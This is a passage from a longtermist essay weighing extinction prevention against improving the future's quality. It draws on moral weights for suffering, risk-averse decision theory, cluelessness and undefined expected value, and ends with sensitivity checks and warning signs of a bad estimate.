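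The curves are easy to misread because their horizontal axis is roughly logarithmic in both directions. The step from a value of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ looks about as wide as the step from 1 to 10¹⁰, but the change in value is ten billion times larger. OscarD found no strong arguments for any particular shape and suspected that people mostly rely on intuition.

In the comments, Nathan Barnard objects that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make extinction the priority, because it also lowers the value of the future, and what matters is how much people can reduce the risk. Vasco Grilo doubts that preventing extinction soon makes astronomically good futures much likelier. He thinks most of the probability it frees will go to futures only slightly better than extinction, just as a pen missing from a desk is probably still somewhere in the house. OscarD replies that it is more natural to spread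 the probability across all the other futures in proportion. That seems right as a starting point, because a civilisation that escapes an asteroid carries on much as it would have without the asteroid. But the need for some kinds of rescue is evidence about what the world is like, so the proportions may change in those cases.

### Which worlds get saved

A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely possibilities. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an expected value of 19% if it survives. A badly run world has a 38% risk and an expected value of 1%. Out of every 40 catastrophes, 38 happen in the badly run world, so if our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is the badly run one. The future we saved therefore has an expected value of only 1.9%.

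Forethought compares this with the simple average of 10% and concludes that preventing catastrophes is about a fifth as valuable as it looked. The gap is slightly larger under the proper definition of F, which is the expected value given survival. Well-run worlds survive more often, so F is 12%, and the saved futures are worth about a sixth of that.

How much this matters depends on the risk. A badly run world is no more likely to be in an asteroid's path, although it may be worse at deflecting one. A war or an engineered pandemic is much stronger evidence about the society that caused it. For AI, Forethought mentions a possible effect in the other direction. If superintelligence needs very little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but each computer could also produce far more of whatever is valuable. Forethought considers the first effect stronger but admits that this is debatable.

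The effect can also change whether preventing extinction is good. Suppose that in the invented case, the futures saved from extinction are half as likely as usual to be mostly-great and twice as likely to be net-negative. The break-even weight for saving them is then 2.9 instead of 8.25. Someone with a weight of 4 would think that humanity's survival is good on average, but that saving these particular worlds is slightly bad.

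### Leaving the choice to later generations

Extinction is permanent, but people who survive can learn more and change course. Bostrom therefore argued that survival has great option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. If the future turned out to be terrible, our descendants could even decide to end it.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, replies that descendants who are both able and motivated to change course are unlikely to be living in a terrible future, so the option to change course is most likely to exist in futures where it isn't needed.

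This supports Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that option value is small. If our descendants peacefully ended one in ten of the net-negative futures in the invented case, the break-even weight would rise only from 8.25 to about 9.2. Our descendants would also need a reason to end those futures rather than improve them.

Rozendal gives pessimists a more promising reason to support work on preventing extinction. Most pandemics and wars that could kill everyone are far more likely to kill only some people, and the survivors might build a worse civilisation. Preventing these disasters could therefore improve the future even if survival is bad on average. In the invented case with a weight of 10, each percentage point moved from extinction to survival loses 0.2 thousandths. The same project makes up for this loss if it also stops just one sixtieth of a percentage point of futures from turning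 from mediocre to net-negative. Near the break-even weight, side effects like this can easily matter more than the direct effect on extinction.

### How much progress is possible

A project's value depends on how many percentage points of probability it moves and how much each point is worth. At a suffering weight of 4, moving one point from mediocre to mostly-great futures is worth about as much as moving 18 points from extinction to survival. Work to prevent extinction therefore does more good if the same money moves more than about 18 times as many points.

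Forethought compares work on survival and flourishing by the size of each problem, how few resources already go to it, and how much progress extra resources would bring. It guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. But if flourishing is only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, the ratio of 36 falls to 3.6, and in the opposite case it rises to 360. With Forethought's lowest ratio, 1.9, the range is about 0.2 to 19, so survival could be the better cause.

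The argument about neglect relies partly on how much people would pay to stay alive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies. No similar demand exists for putting distant galaxies to good use. Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett objected in the symposium that officials use the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would pay to prevent extinction. They are probably right about the number, but most people do want to live, and hardly anyone thinks about distant galaxies.

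The same fact makes work on flourishing harder. OscarD pointed out that work on extinction has more potential allies. Some work on flourishing would meet resistance, for example if people want to own digital minds that ought to have rights. Tyler John described most attempts to change the long-term future as bids for power by people with particular values, who must compete with everyone else who wants it. He thought this favoured changes that don't redistribute power until later, when fewer people are competing for it.

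MacAskill's main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover once looked hopeless too. He was sceptical of it when there were hardly any organisations to fund or work for, but years of research and new institutions made the field tractable. The precedent is encouraging, though people choosing examples in hindsight tend to pick fields that succeeded. Forethought concedes that work on flourishing may take years to produce results and that superintelligence could arrive first.

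In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen raised the separate worry that extinction lasts forever, while changes to values and institutions may fade over time unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he considers a lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. If a change has only a 5% chance of lasting, a project on values has to move 20 times as many points to achieve the same expected gain as it would if the change were certain to last.

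A high risk of extinction also makes it harder to know which work on flourishing would help. If extinction is 99% likely, the worlds that survive will mostly be strange ones, perhaps because a coup or a war stopped the development of AI. Work on flourishing matters only in those worlds, and a policy that helps after one kind of disruption could do harm after another.

Some people who worry about s-risks have similar doubts. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* for the same debate week had joined the effective altruism movement mainly because of work related to the Center for Reducing Suffering. This voter was very unsure whether anyone could improve the far future, and cited recent posts in which current and former researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk questioned whether people today are well placed to do so. This is second-hand evidence of the researchers' views, but the doubts fit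 the problem, since nobody has yet observed an s-risk or tested a way of preventing one. The voter still supported the organisations because they promote important values, which might do some good in the medium term.

Another voter, Tremlett, was uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, because visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. This is a stronger argument against promoting a detailed utopia than against preventing terrible futures, because people with very different ideals can support preventing them.

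### The argument for hastening extinction

All these rankings use expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens if we are averse to risk instead. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, choosing between two reserves. She is certain to see 49 new species at the first, while at the second she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems rational to choose the first.

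Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and reduces the probability of doing at least as well as each one. In his main example, these probabilities are raised to the power of 1.5, so Sheila would treat a 50% chance of 100 species as worth about 35 for certain. Small chances of the best outcome shrink proportionally far more, and the weight they lose goes to worse outcomes.

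Pettigrew applies this risk-averse rule to a long happy future with a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally intense long miserable one with a probability of one in ten million. In expected value, the happy future counts 100 times as much. Under the rule, its weight falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises to about one in 6.7 million, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much. Hastening a painless extinction then ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above preventing extinction. Pettigrew finds that this ranking holds for any current probability of extinction, but it can fail if art, knowledge and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times better. For a slightly more risk-averse person, those goods would have to improve the happy future much more to change the ranking.

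The same rule has a weaker effect in the invented case, where most of the surviving futures are mediocre and small chances matter less. For someone choosing between certain extinction and certain survival, the rule lowers the break-even suffering weight from 8.25 to about 3.5. Survival remains better if happiness and suffering have equal weight. But 3.5 is below every weight in MacAskill's range, so someone who combines his weights with this much risk aversion would prefer extinction.

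Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should often act as if they did when others could be harmed. For example, a climber deciding whether to lead a roped group up a dangerous slope should probably turn back if a few of the group would prefer to. He doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, and he remains agnostic.

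In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that the climber's duty may simply be to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that people's attitudes to risk can depend on what we do now. If one policy would produce cautious descendants and another bold ones, it is unclear whose attitude we should adopt.

Their more practical reply is that people worried about a miserable future should try to make it tolerable. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, a tolerable future is better than none, whatever one's attitude to risk. This advantage is small in the invented case. With a weight of 4, replacing a point of net-negative futures with extinction gains 4 thousandths, while replacing it with mediocre futures gains 4.5 thousandths. The argument therefore depends mostly on what people can actually do. Preventing tyranny,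 war and cruelty to animals also helps people alive today, and it can win broad support. A painless, voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, and the violent alternatives could leave survivors in a worse world, raising the risk of the futures they were meant to prevent.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that Buchak's theory can have strange implications for option value. Suppose two inhabited planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and a risk-averse person considers that gamble too dangerous. Humanity could end its own civilisation now, or wait for a 50% chance of becoming able to end the other one too. Under the theory, acting now can be the better choice, even though waiting might prevent the same unacceptable gamble on the other planet. This happens because waiting adds a middling outcome, with both planets empty, which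 takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this refutes the theory, but it is a good reason not to rely on the theory alone for an irreversible decision.

No one seems to have surveyed people working on s-risks about seeking extinction, but published work in the field strongly suggests they don't favor it. Althaus and Gloor recommended cooperating with people who want humanity to survive. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay on why altruists should be cooperative, and another that calls it suspicious when antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, seems to coincide with the best way to reduce suffering. When someone in the *Discussion Thread* asked why a person who thinks the future is bad shouldn't try to cause extinction, another user answered that it would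 be hard to do without breaking rules such as those against lying and killing.

Those rules matter even to someone who judges actions only by their results. A movement known for wanting everyone dead would lose the allies it needs to prevent the worst futures, and its members could be wrong about the break-even weight.

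## Checking whether the estimate can support a decision

All these rankings use numbers that are partly guesses. Some philosophers go further and think that nobody can estimate the value of the long-term future well enough to base a decision on it.

### Not knowing whether the future is good or bad

People who argue for preventing extinction usually assume that the expected value of the future is enormous and positive. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that we can know it is positive. His main evidence is the record of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years scoring experts' political and economic predictions, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some demographers think population forecasts shouldn't go beyond about 30 years. Kruus also uses Karl Popper's argument that history depends on what people discover, and nobody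 can know a discovery before making it.

In the strong form of his view, we know nothing about how good the world will be thousands of years from now. For every utopia, there is an equally plausible dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction is therefore worth only about as much as saving the people who would have died.

Kruus tests this on a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion on health systems removes 1% of this century's risk of human extinction from biological threats. He compares this spending with GiveWell's top global health charities, which he puts at $100 per year of life. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ good years of life, the spending is cheaper than the charities on five of the model's six estimates of the risk. If we count only the 4 × 10¹¹ years that people now alive have left, he finds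 that it is cheaper on just one.

Weak cluelessness means that we know something about the distant future, but so little that our ignorance should affect our decisions. Kruus calculates that a 50.1% chance of a net-positive future is enough for the spending to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. He concludes that extinction work is quite robust to weak cluelessness, at least if the future population is large.

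However, Kruus's calculations seem to leave out that the money removes only a hundredth of the risk. On the highest estimate, a 2% chance of catastrophe, the strong form should give a cost of $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 × 4 × 10¹¹), or about $3,100 per year of life, but he reports $32. With the correction, the spending is less cost-effective than the charities on all six estimates under the strong form. Under the weak form, in a model like his where net value is spread evenly among the good futures and among the bad ones, the chance of a net-positive future must be about 81% for the spending to be more cost-effective on four estimates. The 50.1% figure is right only for the highest estimate of the risk. His case against extinction work is therefore stronger than he thought, though a much larger future population would bring the required probability back down towards 50%.

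The strong form still assumes too much. Poor forecasts show that the future could turn out in very different ways, but not that good and bad futures are equally likely. Treating them as equally likely relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different results depending on how one divides up the futures. If far more people want to create happiness than misery, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, a utopia and its mirror image aren't equally plausible. Kruus considers a related objection, that human lives are rarely worse than nothing, and replies that digital minds and wild animals may fare much worse than humans. That reply is a fair reason for doubt, but it is also information about the distant future, which the strong form assumes we don't have.

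Kruus makes an exception for s-risks. Even if survival has an expected value of zero, turning a terrible future into a tolerable one would be enormously valuable. But someone who knew nothing about the distant future couldn't tell which actions would do this, so the exception makes more sense under the weak form.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Any list of possible futures is incomplete, and its entries are vague. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that this prevents us from ranking actions by their total consequences. He groups everything nobody has conceived of into a "catch-all" outcome, to which we can hardly assign a value. Even a familiar outcome such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of reachable space. DiGiovanni sees no good basis for choosing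 between a weight of 0.2 and one of 0.8 for the paperclip universe.

He therefore uses imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Andreas Mogensen had already applied this rule to the priorities of effective altruists in *Maximal Cluelessness*.

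Suppose a surviving civilisation will be either kind or cruel, and our evidence allows any probability of kindness from 20% to 80%.

| Project | Gain if kind | Gain if cruel | Expected gain at 20% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10 | −5 | −2 | 7 |
| Build a hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The hospital is better at 20% and preventing extinction is better at 80%, so neither is better overall. They aren't equally good either, because then a slight improvement to the hospital would make it the better option overall. A slightly improved hospital, worth 2.5, is still better than preventing extinction at 20% and worse at 80%.

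DiGiovanni uses research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned as a real example. He guesses that its effect on the chance of a permanent AI takeover could be anywhere from a decrease of two percentage points to an increase of one. It could raise the chance by making AI companies complacent. He says he made the numbers up, and that nobody can justify much narrower ranges. The possibilities we know about may also be a biased sample. For example, people who like to act tend to think of reasons why acting would help, and anxious people may notice more of the dangers.

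DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, across all of time and space, gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. In a later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), he adds that this doesn't make everything pointless, because people still have reasons to be honest and compassionate.

DiGiovanni argues that discovering a new danger should change our view of the dangers we haven't discovered yet, and that we then have no reason to assume the effects we haven't thought of are exactly as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out.

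In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of his argument. Elliott Thornley won with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out many actions. Suppose a half-hearted prevention project gains 6 if civilisation is kind and loses 3 if it is cruel. It isn't the best option at any probability of kindness, and it always does worse than a lottery with a 60% chance of the full prevention project and a 40% chance of the hospital. Thornley would reject the half-hearted project and choose something that is best under at least one distribution. His rule still permits both the hospital and the full project. In the comments, he conceded that his practical test for finding actions to reject doesn't work as stated.

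Magnus Vinding's entry, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticises the maximality rule because any one distribution can block a preference. Suppose the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, could be anywhere from just below zero to a million. The rule doesn't favour the action, but it would if a tiny piece of evidence raised the lower end just above zero. Vinding thinks one option can be better than another to a degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of half their widths. The expected value of preventing extinction runs from −2 to 7, with a midpoint of 2.5, and that of the hospital is always 2. The result is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a full preference, so prevention is slightly better.

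This seems more sensible than a veto, but the result depends heavily on the ends of the ranges. If the lowest probability of kindness is 10% instead of 20%, the midpoint for prevention falls to 1.75 and the hospital comes out ahead. DiGiovanni raised a similar worry in the comments, that the ends may be too vague to determine which option is better.

According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the three judges read 76 essays without significantly changing their minds. DiGiovanni himself was one of the judges, so this is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. The argument is most convincing when two options are close or their possible side effects are large. It works less well against a claim such as "most surviving futures are not mostly-great", which doesn't require us to predict what any project will do.

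### When the average does not exist

Even someone with exact probabilities may be unable to calculate an expected value. Suppose a torch one metre from an endless straight wall points towards it at a random angle, and we measure how far the beam lands to the right of the nearest point, counting distances to the left as negative. About 6% of beams land more than 10 metres away, 0.6% more than 100 metres away and 0.06% more than a kilometre away. Landing beyond ten times the distance is only about ten times less likely, so rare, distant hits keep affecting the average however many hits we measure. The average of a thousand hits is as unpredictable as a single hit. These distances follow the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean even though it is symmetric about zero. The hits on the right contribute infinity and those on the left contribute minus infinity, and the sum of the two has no definite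 value.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined. In his model, civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may found others or die out. As clusters multiply, total extinction becomes less likely, so civilisation has a small chance of lasting for an extraordinarily long time. The total value is always finite, but in a simplified version of the model, a total ten times larger is only about three times less likely. If the total can be either good or bad, its expected value is undefined.

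Even a small credence in this model causes the problem, because if we mix it with models that have a mean, the mixture still has no mean. We then can't use expected value theory to rank any two actions, or even to show that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices when they lead to exactly the same prospects.

Wilkinson's solution is a rule he calls Invariant Value Theory. He ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes the same small fraction of probability from each end, and averages the rest. The option's value is the number this average approaches as the fraction removed shrinks toward zero. For the torch, that number is zero, as the symmetry suggests. To compare two options, he matches their outcomes by rank and applies the same procedure to the differences. If saving a child improves every possible outcome by the same amount, saving the child is better by that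 amount under the rule.

The rule has drawbacks. It violates independence, one of the four conditions for measuring value with gambles. Cutting equally from both ends may also look arbitrary, though Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts always give the natural answer for symmetric prospects. The rule also implies that if the huge totals are more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people today.

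For suffering-focused readers, the same result can reverse. Suppose that in the simplified model, huge good totals are twice as likely as equally huge bad ones, and the bad ones are pure suffering. Survival is then better than extinction only if suffering gets less than four times the weight of happiness. Above that weight, no finite benefit could make up for the harm of survival. The rule makes the options comparable again, but a small change in one moral weight can switch which option is better by an unlimited amount.

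If value has an upper and a lower limit, its mean always exists. Wilkinson also considers giving extreme outcomes less influence by averaging the square root of their size. In the simplified model, that average is still undefined, but an average of cube roots would be defined.

Futures can be ranked from worst to best even if their mean value doesn't exist. The best feasible future is defined by a percentile of that ranking, so it still has a value, and we can still ask what share of surviving futures achieves more than half of that value.

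### Varying the inputs

A sensitivity check shows which conclusions depend on which guesses. The analyst gives each input a range wide enough that a value outside it would be very surprising. They vary the inputs one at a time, then together, and record which conclusions still hold. If most of the conclusions depend on one input, they ask what evidence would change their estimate of it.

The table below does this for the invented case used earlier to rank work on extinction, suffering and flourishing. Mostly-great futures are worth 0.8, extinction is worth 0, and the net-negative futures contain only suffering. The ranges are illustrative.

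| Input | Start | Range | Value of survival across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that is mostly-great | 5% | 1% to 25% | 0.013 to 0.193 |
| Share that is net-negative | 10% | 1% to 20% | 0.083 to −0.003 |
| Value of a mediocre future | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.009 to 0.128 |
| Suffering in a net-negative future | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.079 to −0.318 |
| Weight of suffering | 4 | 1 to 10 | 0.073 to −0.018 |

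With the starting values, survival is worth 0.043. The conclusion that survival is good is fragile, because changing any one of three of the five inputs can reverse it. Smaller changes can also reverse it when combined. Survival is still good if either the net-negative share rises to 15% or the weight rises to 6, but it is bad if both happen.

Another fragile conclusion is that turning a mediocre future into a mostly-great one gains more than turning a net-negative future into a mediocre one. As before, it fails if the weight of suffering is above 7. It also fails if the amount of suffering is above 0.175.

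In every combination of inputs, turning a mediocre future into a mostly-great one gains more than turning extinction into an average surviving future. In the combination least favourable to this conclusion, the gains are 0.65 and 0.31. At least 75% of surviving futures also lack flourishing in every combination, but this follows directly from the range chosen for the first input.

The amount of suffering in a net-negative future has by far the largest effect, and raising it from 0.1 to about 0.2 is enough to reverse both fragile conclusions. In the earlier rough estimate, it was 0.02 when suffering is a by-product and 0.5 when someone causes it deliberately. The average of those figures passes 0.175 if about a third of net-negative futures result from deliberate harm, whereas the estimate used one in nine. Evidence about how often powerful agents would carry out threats, or whether useful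 digital workers need to suffer, could therefore change the ranking. The weight given to suffering is a moral judgement, so more evidence won't settle it.

The check so far covers how good the outcomes are, not whether a project would bring them about. DiGiovanni treats these as separate requirements, and an action can fail either one. Suppose a steering project shifts one percentage point of probability from mediocre to mostly-great futures if it works, and the reverse if it backfires. With the starting values, if the chance of backfiring exceeds about 47%, the project is no longer better than one that reliably reduces extinction risk by one percentage point.

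Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* suggests a way to find where such a judgement starts to depend on an arbitrary choice. The method starts with an easy case, such as whether to press a button that will certainly cause a catastrophe. It then adds the real uncertainties and possible side effects one at a time, checking after each whether the answer now depends on such a choice.

### Signs of a bad estimate

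Some problems are visible before anyone varies an input:

- The estimate is a share of "possible futures", with no measure to show whether the author counted them or weighed them by probability.
- The author chose the zero point after seeing the results. Survival is worth 0.043 in the starting case if extinction leaves space empty. If aliens would otherwise use the same resources to create something worth 0.05, survival makes the universe worse by 0.007. Both zero points are defensible, but choosing late makes it easy to pick the convenient one.
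- The author treats a share as an average. "The future will achieve 10% of its potential" doesn't mean that it has a 10% chance of being great.
- The result is more precise than its inputs. The earlier figure of 4% for futures made net-negative by by-product suffering is the product of four guesses. If each guess could be 20 percentage points too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.4% to 18%.
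- The conclusion supports work the author already does. This doesn't make it wrong, but people find it easier to think of considerations that favour their own plans. One precaution is to have someone who works on a different problem set the ranges before anyone calculates the result.
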